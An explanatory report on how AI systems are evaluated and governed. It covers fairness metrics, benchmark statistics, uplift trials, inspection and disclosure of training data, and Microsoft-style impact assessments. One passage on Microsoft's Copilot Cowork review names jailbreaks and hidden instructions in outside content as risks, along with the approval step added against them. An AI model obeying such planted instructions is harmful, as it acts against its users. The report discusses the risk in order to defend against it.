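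IEEE 7003, a standard on algorithmic bias, covers the process around the metrics but sets no universal fairness metric or threshold. Developers who follow it keep a "bias profile" that records whom the system may affect, what the data represent, and how the team evaluated and handled the risks. An applicant's lawyer might find this profile more useful than a good score, because it should show who chose the metric and why.

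| Document | Metrics | Groups to compare | Uncertainty | Who sets the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's practices | Surveys, overall performance, FPR and FNR | Subgroups that the developer chooses | No specific advice | Developer |
| Microsoft's Standard, version 2 | Chosen by the team, except allocation rates for resources and opportunities | Groups at risk, including combinations of factors | No specific requirement | Product team |
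| AI RMF, Measure | Chosen according to the most significant risks | Depends on the system's context | Expected with test results | Organisation |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Standard classification metrics | Concerned mainly with comparing models | Statistical tests | Outside its scope |
| IEEE 7003 | Chosen and justified by the developer | Groups the system may affect | No universal method | Developer |

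Uncertainty deserves more attention than Google and Microsoft gave it. Suppose the lender had tested a tenth as many people and found the same rates, with 10 of 50 reliable borrowers wrongly flagged in group A and 4 of 80 in group B. The gap would still be 15 points, but its 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, would run from about 3 to 27 points. If the lender's limit were 10 points, the lender couldn't tell from the test whether the model met it. With the original 2,000 people, the interval is about 11 to 19 points, so the model clearly fails. Microsoft's advice to examine combinations of factors is good, but following it makes each group smaller and the gaps between groups more uncertain.

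There is a reasonable case for letting each organisation set its own pass mark, since a limit that suits loans would make no sense for song recommendations, but a guideline for one sector could specify a number. In 1978, US agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring under which they generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's as evidence of adverse impact. If the lender were an employer, its rates of 50 and 80 per cent would give a ratio of 0.63, below the 0.8 threshold. The rule is crude and settles the choice of metric by ignoring error rates, but it prevents the employer from choosing a more convenient threshold after seeing the results.

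### Benchmarks for general-purpose models

People use language models for tasks as different as drafting contracts and fixing programs. Nobody can list all these tasks, and many have no single right answer. Evaluators therefore rely on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks, usually scored automatically), people's ratings of the output, and trials of what people can do with the model's help.

Microsoft's Standard already reflected part of this difficulty. One of its fairness goals aimed to limit stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs from systems that describe or depict people. Teams had to plan and carry out an evaluation and tell customers about the risks. They had to set numerical targets for service quality and allocation, but not for these harms. Microsoft acknowledged that methods for reducing them were less advanced.

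NIST released a draft on benchmarks, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, is aimed mainly at technical staff who evaluate AI systems at developers, deployers or outside evaluators. The practices are voluntary and cover three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results.

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) summarises NIST's recommendation that evaluators write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result, then check whether a benchmark measures it directly or is only a proxy. For instance, a bank that wants a model to answer customers' questions could learn something from a test of financial knowledge, but not whether the model stays polite when a customer is angry. NIST considers benchmarks best suited to structured, stable tasks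 with verifiable answers.

A test's settings can also change its result. Letting a model reason for longer may raise both its score and the cost, so a comparison is misleading if one model was allowed more reasoning than another. Internet access is riskier because the model may find the answers online, but a test without it may be a poor measure of how a product that normally searches the web will perform. Evaluators have to weigh comparability against realism, and NIST asks them to document the settings they choose.

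An average score can also hide how reliable a model is. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to make reliability a separate objective alongside capability. Two agents might each complete an average of 70 out of 100 tasks. The first always succeeds at the same 70, so its owner can give the remaining 30 to a person. The second has a 70 per cent chance of success at every task, so its owner has to check everything. If each agent attempts every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 70 tasks, and the second on only about 17 (0.7⁵ = 0.168).

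Researchers at Princeton University tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, using twelve measures of reliability. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could make an agent fail, and most agents couldn't predict which tasks they would get wrong. The researchers call these findings preliminary. They used few benchmarks and were recommending their own metrics. The models are also a generation or more behind those on sale in late 2026, so the findings may no longer describe current models. They do show that an evaluator can't infer reliability from accuracy.

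They also point out that errors differ in severity, since a failed task can mean a wrongly formatted table or a deleted company database. For this reason, they want evaluators to report the worst outcomes as well as the average, and to release transcripts of what the agent did. When they read transcripts from a customer-service benchmark, using a language model as auditor, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. They add that 90 per cent accuracy may be enough for an assistant whose work a person checks, but not for an agent that works alone.

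### How much a benchmark score can prove

NIST published AI 800-3, a companion report on statistics, in February 2026. Its summary, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

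The uncertainty of a result depends on whether it measures benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, has 198 items. If a model answers 80 per cent correctly, the usual formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 74 to 86 per cent for its generalized accuracy, because another 198 questions might have been easier or harder. The interval for benchmark accuracy is narrower because the questions are fixed, and the only uncertainty is whether the model would give the same answers again. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company could then truthfully advertise that its model beat a rival on the benchmark without having shown that it was better at science questions in general.

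NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks and compared the usual averages with a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty together. The method usually gave more precise estimates of generalized accuracy, but it required extra assumptions about the data. It also separated variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. A group of models averaged about 83 per cent on two sets of reasoning problems. On word problems about small tables, they were fairly consistent on any given question but did much better on some questions than on others. On problems about logical fallacies, they were more likely to change their answer when asked the same question again. The Princeton researchers wanted evaluators to report this distinction, which the average does not show.

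NIST also found that the difficulty of GPQA-Diamond questions for models was only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned. The writers may have misjudged the questions, or different things may be hard for models than for people. In the second case, a manager who tries a chatbot on a few questions that people find hard may learn little about where it will fail.

Models may also have seen a public benchmark's questions in training, which would inflate their scores. In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses data that developers haven't seen, as Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, participation is voluntary, and NIST warned against reading too much into early results from a small number of tasks. But outsiders can't find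 and correct mistakes in a secret test the way the Princeton researchers did with a public benchmark. When they removed wrongly graded tasks, nearly all the agents turned out to be better at predicting their own success than they had seemed.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, published best practices for automated evaluations in July. The guidance doesn't cover how to build an evaluation, how to interpret the results, or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Leaving out interpretation is understandable in a technical document that has to suit several governments, but a deployer who follows it will still need to decide what score is good enough.

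In August, NIST offered some help with that problem in another draft, AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). It describes a four-stage method for assembling tests around an organisation's own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, which the AI RMF already calls for. Because the method is meant for anything from a statistical model to an AI agent, the organisation must again supply the objectives.

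### Human ratings and uplift trials

Some qualities, such as whether advice is clear or an answer is rude, need human judges. NIST's ARIA programme tests language models with people. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* explains that the programme combines expert annotations with feedback from human testers and adds up the results in a tree. A reader can start from the overall score and then look at its parts. The parts are more informative than the total, because experts and testers may disagree for good reasons and a single score would hide the disagreement. For example, a doctor might mark down a health answer that a patient found reassuring. After the pilot, NIST was still developing ways to carry measurement uncertainty through to the overall score.

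Uplift studies measure how much access to a model changes what people can accomplish, which ratings of its answers don't show. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes these studies as treating the system's assistance as an "intervention", much as a medical trial treats a drug. Typically, evaluators randomly assign volunteers to work on a task either with the model or with only ordinary tools, and compare the results.

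Suppose 30 of 100 people succeed at a task with the model and 20 of 100 succeed without it. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −2 to 22. If the task is filling in a tax return, the company shouldn't advertise that its model helps, because the trial is compatible with no effect. If the task is a step in making a weapon, the same result should worry the company, because it is also compatible with the model more than doubling the success rate. As with the fire alarm, how to read the result depends on which error would do more harm, so an evaluator looking for danger has to consider the upper end of the range.

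It is becoming harder to recruit a comparison group to work without AI. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers about 20 per cent slower in the first half of 2025. When it began a larger trial that August, more programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. It concluded that the new data were an unreliable guide to how AI tools now affect programmers' speed.

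Becker and colleagues note that refusals of this kind probably make AI look less useful than it is. Imagine 100 programmers, of whom 40 would save half their time with AI and 60 would save a tenth. The average saving is 26 per cent. If 30 of the 40 who gain most refuse to take part because they might have to work without AI, the average among the remaining 70 is only about 16 per cent. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it happens after those people have left. The same bias would matter more in a trial of dangerous tasks, where it could make a model appear safer than it is.

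NIST said in January that it expected to write guidance on more types of evaluation. On 24 November it released a draft of one such guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), numbered SP 2400-801, and it is accepting comments until 22 February 2027.

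## Inspecting training and test data

Google's third recommendation is to examine the raw data directly, because a model reflects the examples it learned from. Developers usually split their examples into training data, which the model learns from, and test data, which they hold back to measure how well the model works. Mistakes in the training data can make a model worse, and developers may not notice if the test data also contains mistakes. Google lists questions for developers to ask, each of which corresponds to a known failure.

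### What can be wrong with data

The list begins with missing values. The Pima Indians Diabetes dataset, used for decades to teach machine learning, holds the medical records of 768 women, 35 of whom have a recorded diastolic blood pressure of zero. The zeros must mean "not measured", but a model treats them as readings. They lower the column's average only from 72 to 69, which still looks plausible, so a developer who checked only the average would probably miss the problem. Sorting the column would reveal it in seconds.

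Wrong labels are harder to spot. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for them in ten popular datasets of images, text and audio. Their software flagged examples whose labels disagreed with a model's predictions, and crowd workers who reviewed these examples confirmed about half of the suspected errors. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of test labels were wrong on average across the datasets, and at least 6 per cent in ImageNet, a collection of photographs long used to rank image classifiers. On the examples with corrected labels, some small models did better than larger ones that had beaten them on the original labels.

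Tests for language models have the same problem. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimates that 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of knowledge, contain an error. Among the virology questions checked, 57 per cent did. If the answer key is wrong for 6 questions in 100, a model that answers every question correctly scores 94, and one that scores 95 must have matched at least one of the wrong answers. Google suggests giving annotators some questions with known answers, which is an easy way to find out whose labels need rechecking.

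Google then asks whether the sample matches the system's users and the conditions they will use it in. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80 per cent of one standard set of face photographs and 86 per cent of another. On a more balanced set, commercial programs that guessed a person's gender were wrong for up to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women, but for less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. A company that tested its program only on the older sets could have reported a good average without noticing this difference.

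Training-serving skew is the gap between a model's performance in training and in use. Google encountered it with its system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which was trained on high-quality scans. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede et al., 2020) examines how nurses in Thailand used the system. Some clinics had no properly darkened room for taking the photographs, and the system rejected about a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. The skew existed from the first day of use, unlike drift, which develops as conditions change.

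Google recommends dropping redundant features (a model's inputs, such as age or price). *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a Google paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), describes a company that changes its product numbers and leaves both the old and new ones in the model. The model keeps relying on the old numbers for some products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that supplies them, and the predictions for those products go wrong.

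The last question is whether the labels are proxies for something else. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted how much patients would cost, as a proxy for how ill they were. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of the patients chosen from 18 to 47 per cent. Cleaning the data would not have helped, because the cost records were accurate; someone had to check whether cost was a good measure of illness.

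### What to check and what to write down

Version 2 of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard required teams to keep written records, whereas Google doesn't tell developers to record their answers. A team first had to document what data the system needed, given its intended uses, the people involved and the places where it would operate. For a program that ranks job applications, one requirement might be past applications from every country where employers will use it. The team also had to document how it would collect, label and clean the data and check it against the requirements. It then had to evaluate every dataset and record the results.

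The best part of this goal is the order of its steps, because a team that opens the dataset first may conclude that the data it already has is what it needs. A team doing Microsoft's fit-for-purpose analysis, which covered a model's inputs as well as its output, might have caught the confusion of cost with illness if it had thought to check for it. Under a separate fairness goal, teams checked whether the data covered the demographic groups at risk of worse service, and collected more where there were gaps. But Microsoft set no minimum amount of data or maximum share of errors.

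In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft describes new templates for data summaries and more internal software for data governance. These could make the records easier to find and compare, though a template doesn't ensure that the information teams enter is accurate.

In the Map function of the AI RMF, NIST describes an organisation that has documented how it collects and selects data, including whether the data are available, representative and suitable. ISO and IEC break the subject into five data controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. An organisation must document:

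- its processes for managing data during development;
- where it acquired its data and how it selected them;
- its requirements for data quality;
- a process for recording provenance, meaning where data came from and what happened to them afterwards;
- how it prepares data, and its criteria for choosing those methods.

The standard's control on data quality is stricter than its control on monitoring, because the organisation must also ensure that the data meet its requirements. But the organisation sets those requirements itself. A company could decide to tolerate 10 per cent wrong labels, and an auditor would mainly check that it had set a limit and kept to it.

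The ISO/IEC 5259 series, published from 2024, helps with choosing the limit. Its second part contains measures for characteristics such as accuracy, completeness, balance and representativeness. Completeness can be measured as the share of records that have a value, so the blood pressure column above, with values in 733 of 768 records, is 95 per cent complete. Later parts cover managing data quality, organising work such as labelling, and what senior managers should oversee. Organisations using the series set their own acceptable values.

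Two draft standards from CEN and CENELEC, prEN 18284 on dataset quality and governance and prEN 18283 on bias, are meant to support the EU AI Act's rules on data for high-risk systems. The European Commission asked for specifications on whether datasets are relevant, representative, complete and correct, and on procedures for finding bias, including discrimination through proxies. Developers can use the drafts to prepare, but the wording may still change.

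| Document | What to check | What record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Google's practices | Errors, coverage, skew, redundant features, stand-in labels | None specified |
| Microsoft's Standard, version 2 | Every dataset against the team's requirements; coverage of groups | Requirements, methods and results |
| AI RMF | Availability, representativeness and suitability | How the organisation collected and selected data |
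| ISO/IEC 42001, Annex A | Data against the organisation's quality requirements | Requirements, acquisition, provenance process and preparation |
| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Measures such as completeness and balance | Quality requirements and measurements |
| IEEE 7003 | What the data represent and whom they leave out | Bias profile |
| prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | Dataset quality and bias | Data-governance procedures, still in draft |

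A datasheet puts much of this record in one document. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the form in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), borrowing the idea from the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, what people should and shouldn't use it for, and who maintains it. One question is whether any information is missing, and an honest answer would have warned users about the zeros. Microsoft recommended a datasheet for recording how well a dataset covers different groups.

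Google's equivalent is the data card. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) arranges it in layers, so that a manager can read a short overview and an engineer can go on to the details. The people who fill in either form may not know about a fault or may prefer not to mention it. Many developers skip such documentation. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a survey which found that only 44 per cent of models on the sharing site Hugging Face had a model card, the corresponding document for a model.

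### Data that nobody can read in full

Sorting a column is easy with 768 records, but large language models are trained on far more data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the amount of text used as more than 10 trillion tokens, a token being a word or part of one. At three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 57,000 years to read it all. Developers of such models therefore have to take samples or search with software.

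Suppose a share r of the items has a defect, and an inspector looks at n items chosen at random. Each item has a 1 − r chance of being sound, so the chance that the inspector finds no defect at all is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If one item in a thousand has a defect, the chance that a sample of 3,000 contains none is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. As a rule of thumb, an inspector who wants a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one defect needs to check 3 ÷ r items, where r is the proportion of items with the defect. This assumes the inspector recognises every defect, and one who overlooks half of them needs to check twice as many items.

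| How common the defect is | Chance that 3,000 items contain none | Items needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1.8 million | 99.8% | 5.4 million |

Inspecting a few thousand items is enough to reveal common faults, such as garbled text or careless labels, but it is nearly useless when checking for content so serious that even one item matters.

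The last row of the table applies to LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to captioned images that the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. Developers trained Stable Diffusion and other image generators on parts of it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that he suspected 3,226 entries of leading to child sexual abuse material. Outside checks had confirmed at least 1,008 of them.

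That is one suspected image in 1.8 million. An inspector looking at one random image a second, eight hours a day, would have needed about 190 days for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. The other 3,225 would still have been in the dataset. The true number was probably higher, because Thiel didn't check everything.

Thiel succeeded because he concentrated on links that LAION's own software had rated as probably unsafe, rather than sampling at random. He compared the images with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which also spared him from viewing or keeping material that is illegal to possess. Narrowing a search can greatly reduce the sample needed. If all the suspected images had been in the riskiest 1 per cent of the dataset, the rate there would have been about one in 18,000, and a sample of about 54,000 would have been enough.

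LAION withdrew the dataset that month. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after using lists from child-protection organisations and Stanford to remove 2,236 links. Around the same time, the company Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION images, from Hugging Face. These steps could not remove the copies that other people had already downloaded, which is a good reason to search the data before release.

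Software has limits too. Fingerprinting finds only images that somebody has already identified. A classifier can find new ones, but if it wrongly flagged just 0.1 per cent of harmless images, it would raise about 5.85 million false alarms in LAION-5B. Google's advice still makes sense for web-scale data if developers sample each source for ordinary faults and run targeted searches for serious ones. They should also record what they searched for, since "we looked at the data" could mean either sampling or a targeted search.

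Outsiders can't easily tell how thoroughly the leading developers do this. OpenAI says its removal of illegal content "may include" keyword rules, fingerprint matching and classifiers. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin objects to similar wording from Microsoft because readers can't tell whether the company took the step. The lab also found no mention of removing child abuse material in the summary from xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok.

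### What leading developers disclose

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which it calls a "common minimal baseline". A developer gives the broad size and type of its data, lists the sources (public datasets, licensed or private data, web crawling, users and synthetic data), and describes how it respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content. The form covers little about data quality, so a developer could complete it without saying how many labels were wrong.

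In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but they found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. When asked whether it had used public data to train the model, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft's internal Standard required far more detailed records, so the lack of detail reflected what the company chose to publish.

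More companies have published summaries since then. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tally by the same research group, now lists 80, including at least one from each of the six companies that had none in January. It also lists 46 models without a summary that the group thinks should have one. The group grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people such as copyright holders. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got a C and a D+. The best grades went to small, open projects, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. The grades are the researchers' judgement, not a legal finding, and they give credit for optional details. A developer that uses only licensed data also has less to explain.

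OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra illustrates the reasons for the low marks. OpenAI names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and does not identify which editions it used. It describes the most relevant websites it crawled by category, such as "legal and government resources". In August the AI Accountability Lab had found no developer that named the specific sites. OpenAI was more precise about synthetic data, naming GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources.

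*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers had changed many of the indicators and gathered the information themselves for six companies. But they also found that some companies had stopped publishing information they used to disclose.

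Training data was one of the weakest areas. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the companies averaged 31 per cent on how they acquired data and 15 per cent on the data's properties, such as size and mix of languages. IBM scored 100 per cent on both, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored zero on properties. The scores predate most of the European summaries. OpenAI, for example, now publishes at least a size range and a sentence about languages.

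### Privacy and trade secrets

Even a developer's own staff can't always look at the raw data. For sensitive data such as medical records, Google recommends computing anonymised summaries instead. The minimum blood pressure would reveal erroneous zeros that the average would hide. Counts can identify people if only one patient in a district has a certain disease, so analysts often suppress small numbers. But small groups are also the ones that a dataset is most likely to cover badly. A team that never recorded ethnicity, perhaps to protect privacy, can't check directly whether it has enough data from each ethnic group.

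Trade secrecy also limits what outsiders can inspect. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers weakened the requirement from "a description" to "a high-level summary" after industry objected. The paper also finds that Anthropic gave the most detail, OpenAI was brief, and Google covered products from Search to YouTube in one short statement. Google did admit that its data may include copyrighted material and personal information.

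xAI sued to block the law. It argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). There is something to this, because a rival could learn from a detailed list of sources. But the court refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that it found the trade-secret claim too abstract. xAI has appealed, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* notes. Meanwhile the company has published summaries in Europe, which suggests that documents this general give away few secrets.

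Developers could disclose more without releasing the whole dataset. Shen and colleagues distinguish written descriptions from several kinds of access, including samples and a service for checking whether a particular book or web page is in the data. Such a service would help an author more than a paragraph about "publicly available data". But a search for exact wording can miss a paraphrase or a translation, so developers would need to define what counts as a match to make clear what a "no" means.

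Descriptions are also hard to verify. A model may have learned from a book without reproducing a passage, and its answers don't show whether people consented to the use of their data or what the annotators earned. Shen and colleagues therefore expect some checks to depend on complaints from workers, suppliers or customers who know that a description is false.

### Building on someone else's model

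A developer who builds on a bought model may never see any of its training data, and so may be unable to meet a requirement like Microsoft's to evaluate every dataset. ISO/IEC 42001 addresses the problem through suppliers, by requiring an organisation to have a process for making sure that what it buys fits its own approach to responsible AI. NIST's AI RMF includes regular monitoring of pre-trained models. Both measures are sensible, but neither gives the developer access to the training data.

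The buyer can ask the vendor about its data, but the answers vary in quality. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) reproduces some answers that vendors gave about AI products for public agencies, scored from 1 to 3 (best). A vendor of software that detects objects in city streets got a 1 for saying that it had collected its data lawfully, "exceeding industry best-practice standards". A vendor of a writing assistant got a 3 for explaining that it trained on a random sample of text from free accounts after removing identifying details. Even from the second answer, a buyer couldn't tell whether the assistant had been trained on enough legal or medical writing to be useful in those fields.

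A model can also inherit gaps in disclosure from the model it is built on. The Polish project SpeakLeash built its Bielik model on one from Mistral. SpeakLeash's summary described the data it had added, including Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland. But Mistral had published no summary when Blankvoort and colleagues checked in January, so readers knew more about SpeakLeash's additions than about the Mistral model.

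The buyer can always inspect its own data, including any examples it uses for further training and, above all, its tests. Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so scores on public benchmarks may partly reflect memorised answers. A bank could instead write 300 questions based on its customers' real problems and keep them off the internet. If the model answered all 300 correctly, the bank could be fairly confident that the model would get fewer than 1 in 100 similar questions wrong, because a model with an error rate of 1 in 100 would answer all 300 correctly only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). The bank would need about 30,000 questions to be equally confident of an error rate below 1 in 10,000.

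## Testing, impact assessment and the decision to release

Checking the data and choosing metrics are two steps in a process that runs from a system's first proposal to its launch. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) is a form that product teams filled in under version 2 of the company's Responsible AI Standard. Before development began, a team had to complete the form and get any approvals its part of the company required. It then had to update the form at least once a year, whenever it added an intended use, and before each new release stage.

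Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) explains how to complete the company's impact assessment form, using an imaginary hospital system as its example. The system learns from one hospital's records and predicts how long each surgery patient will stay, so that the hospital can plan its beds and nurses' shifts.

### Microsoft's form, field by field

On the form, the team first records who is building the system, when they plan to release it, what it is for, and which countries and languages it will serve. The team then lists the intended uses, with a user, a task and a setting for each.

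Microsoft advises teams to start by writing down every use they can think of, "no matter how outlandish", and then to sort the list. For the hospital system, the result looks like this:

| Possible use | Category |
|---|---|
| Staff allocate beds to surgery patients | Intended |
| Administrators schedule nurses' shifts | Intended |
| The hospital refuses patients because the system predicts it will be full | Unsupported |
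| An insurer refuses to pay for days beyond the predicted stay | Unsupported |
| Staff hack into the system to change their shifts | Misuse |

An unsupported use is one that the team can foresee but has not designed or tested the system for. Requiring engineers to write down the insurer's use is helpful because they might otherwise never discuss it. But labeling the use unsupported won't stop an insurer that has the predictions, so the hospital would also have to control who sees them.

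The next part of the form covers each intended use separately. The team explains why the system suits the task, and the guide suggests considering how people solve the problem now and what evidence would show that the system does it better. The team lists everyone with a stake in the use, with possible benefits and harms for each, and identifies demographic groups that the system might serve badly. Four multiple-choice questions then cover how proven the technology is, how complex the task is, how predictable the setting is, and how much control people keep. The options for control range from people only responding to alerts to the system doing nothing until someone approves.

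The team then lists any restricted uses, which the law or Microsoft's own policy limits, along with unsupported uses and known limitations. It also describes how errors and misuse would affect each group. In the hospital, predicting too short a stay could leave the next patient without a bed, while predicting too long a stay could leave a bed empty.

After the section on data requirements, the team gathers all the harms into one table. It matches each harm to a goal in the Standard where it can and writes down its first ideas for reducing that harm. If the team thinks a goal doesn't apply to its system, it has to explain why.

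The form has no column for how likely or serious a harm is. A cancelled operation and an awkward shift get one row each, so reviewers have to work out for themselves which matters more. The sign-off is also weak because, at minimum, a product manager only has to verify that the assessment is complete, not judge whether the team should build the system.

### The review of sensitive uses

That question is more likely to come up in a separate review by Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. A team has to report a system to the office if its use or misuse could:

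- affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as their access to credit, housing or healthcare;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict or undermine human rights.

Because misuse counts, a team can't avoid the review by declaring good intentions. In the hospital example, all five listed uses are sensitive.

Microsoft's 2026 transparency report describes two products that went through this review. One is Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars. The main risks that the reviewers and Microsoft's red team identified were jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), hidden instructions in outside content, harmful output and errors. The product team then made Cowork ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions gave permission. That exception could cover a lot if the instructions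 were vague. Microsoft offered Cowork to a limited group in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June.

Microsoft's Copilot Health answers medical questions. The team worried that it might rely on unreliable sources or answer without enough information. For example, someone who asks about a sore calf may not mention a recent long flight, which would make a blood clot more likely. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and had more than 250 clinicians and members of the public evaluate it. Microsoft had done its user research with US adults, and in May 2026 it released the product to a selected group of them. This was a sensible limit because it kept the product to people whom the evidence covered.

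Both products went ahead, however, and Microsoft picked them as examples. They show how a review can change a product, but not what would make the reviewers refuse one.

### How other guidelines handle the decision

An organisation that claims conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 must assess the impact of its AI systems on individuals, groups and society. The companion guidance, ISO/IEC 42005, covers many of the same topics as Microsoft's form, including foreseeable misuse and thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. It also covers when to assess, who is responsible, who approves the result and when to repeat the assessment. Each organisation sets its own thresholds, so two hospitals could follow the standard and reach opposite decisions about the same system.

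NIST treats the decision to release as a separate step. An organisation that has completed the Map function of the AI RMF should know enough for an initial "go/no-go" decision. Under Manage 1.1, it then determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. If the system presents unacceptable risks, NIST says the organisation should safely stop development and deployment until it can manage them. The framework makes executive leadership responsible for these decisions. Refusing to proceed is a normal outcome of this process, which is an advantage over a form that ends with ideas for reducing harm, although each organisation still sets its own limit on risk.

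Google reviews models and applications separately before launch. A forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, approves the release of models, while applications go through expert risk reviews and other forums. Google's AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, advises on the long-term risks of more general AI.

| Guideline | When the assessment happens | Who decides | Is refusal an explicit outcome? |
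|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's form, 2022 | Before development and each release stage | Reviewers in the team's organisation, with a central office for sensitive uses | No field for it |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | When the organisation plans it, and again after changes | People the organisation names | Depends on the organisation's thresholds |
| AI RMF | After Map and again under Manage 1.1 | Organisation, with executives responsible | Yes |
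| Google's launch reviews | Before launch | Google DeepMind's forum for models, other reviewers for applications | Implied, because the forum approves releases |

### Testing the software

Reviewers need evidence that the system works, and some of it comes from ordinary software engineering. Google advises running unit tests on each component alone, then integration tests on the components together. In the hospital system, a unit test might confirm that the program calculates a patient's age correctly. An integration test could reveal that the model predicts stays in hours while the bed planner reads the numbers as days, an error that would make the plan useless even though each component passed its own tests.

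Google also recommends a fixed reference dataset, which it calls a "gold standard". Developers run every new version on the same examples and compare the results. Suppose the hospital keeps the records of 500 past patients. The old version predicts 400 of the stays to within a day, and the new one predicts 410. The new version may have corrected 40 predictions and spoiled 30 others. If most of those 30 patients had hip replacements, the orthopaedic ward would be worse off. Developers should therefore check which predictions changed as well as the total.

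A reference dataset also becomes less reliable as a team reuses it. If a team tries 20 versions of a system that are all really 80 per cent accurate and make their mistakes independently, the best will score about 83 per cent on the 500 records by luck alone, and the team will probably choose it. Partly for this reason, Google advises developers to update the dataset regularly. After each update, they have to run the old version of the system on the new examples too, or they can't compare it with the new version.

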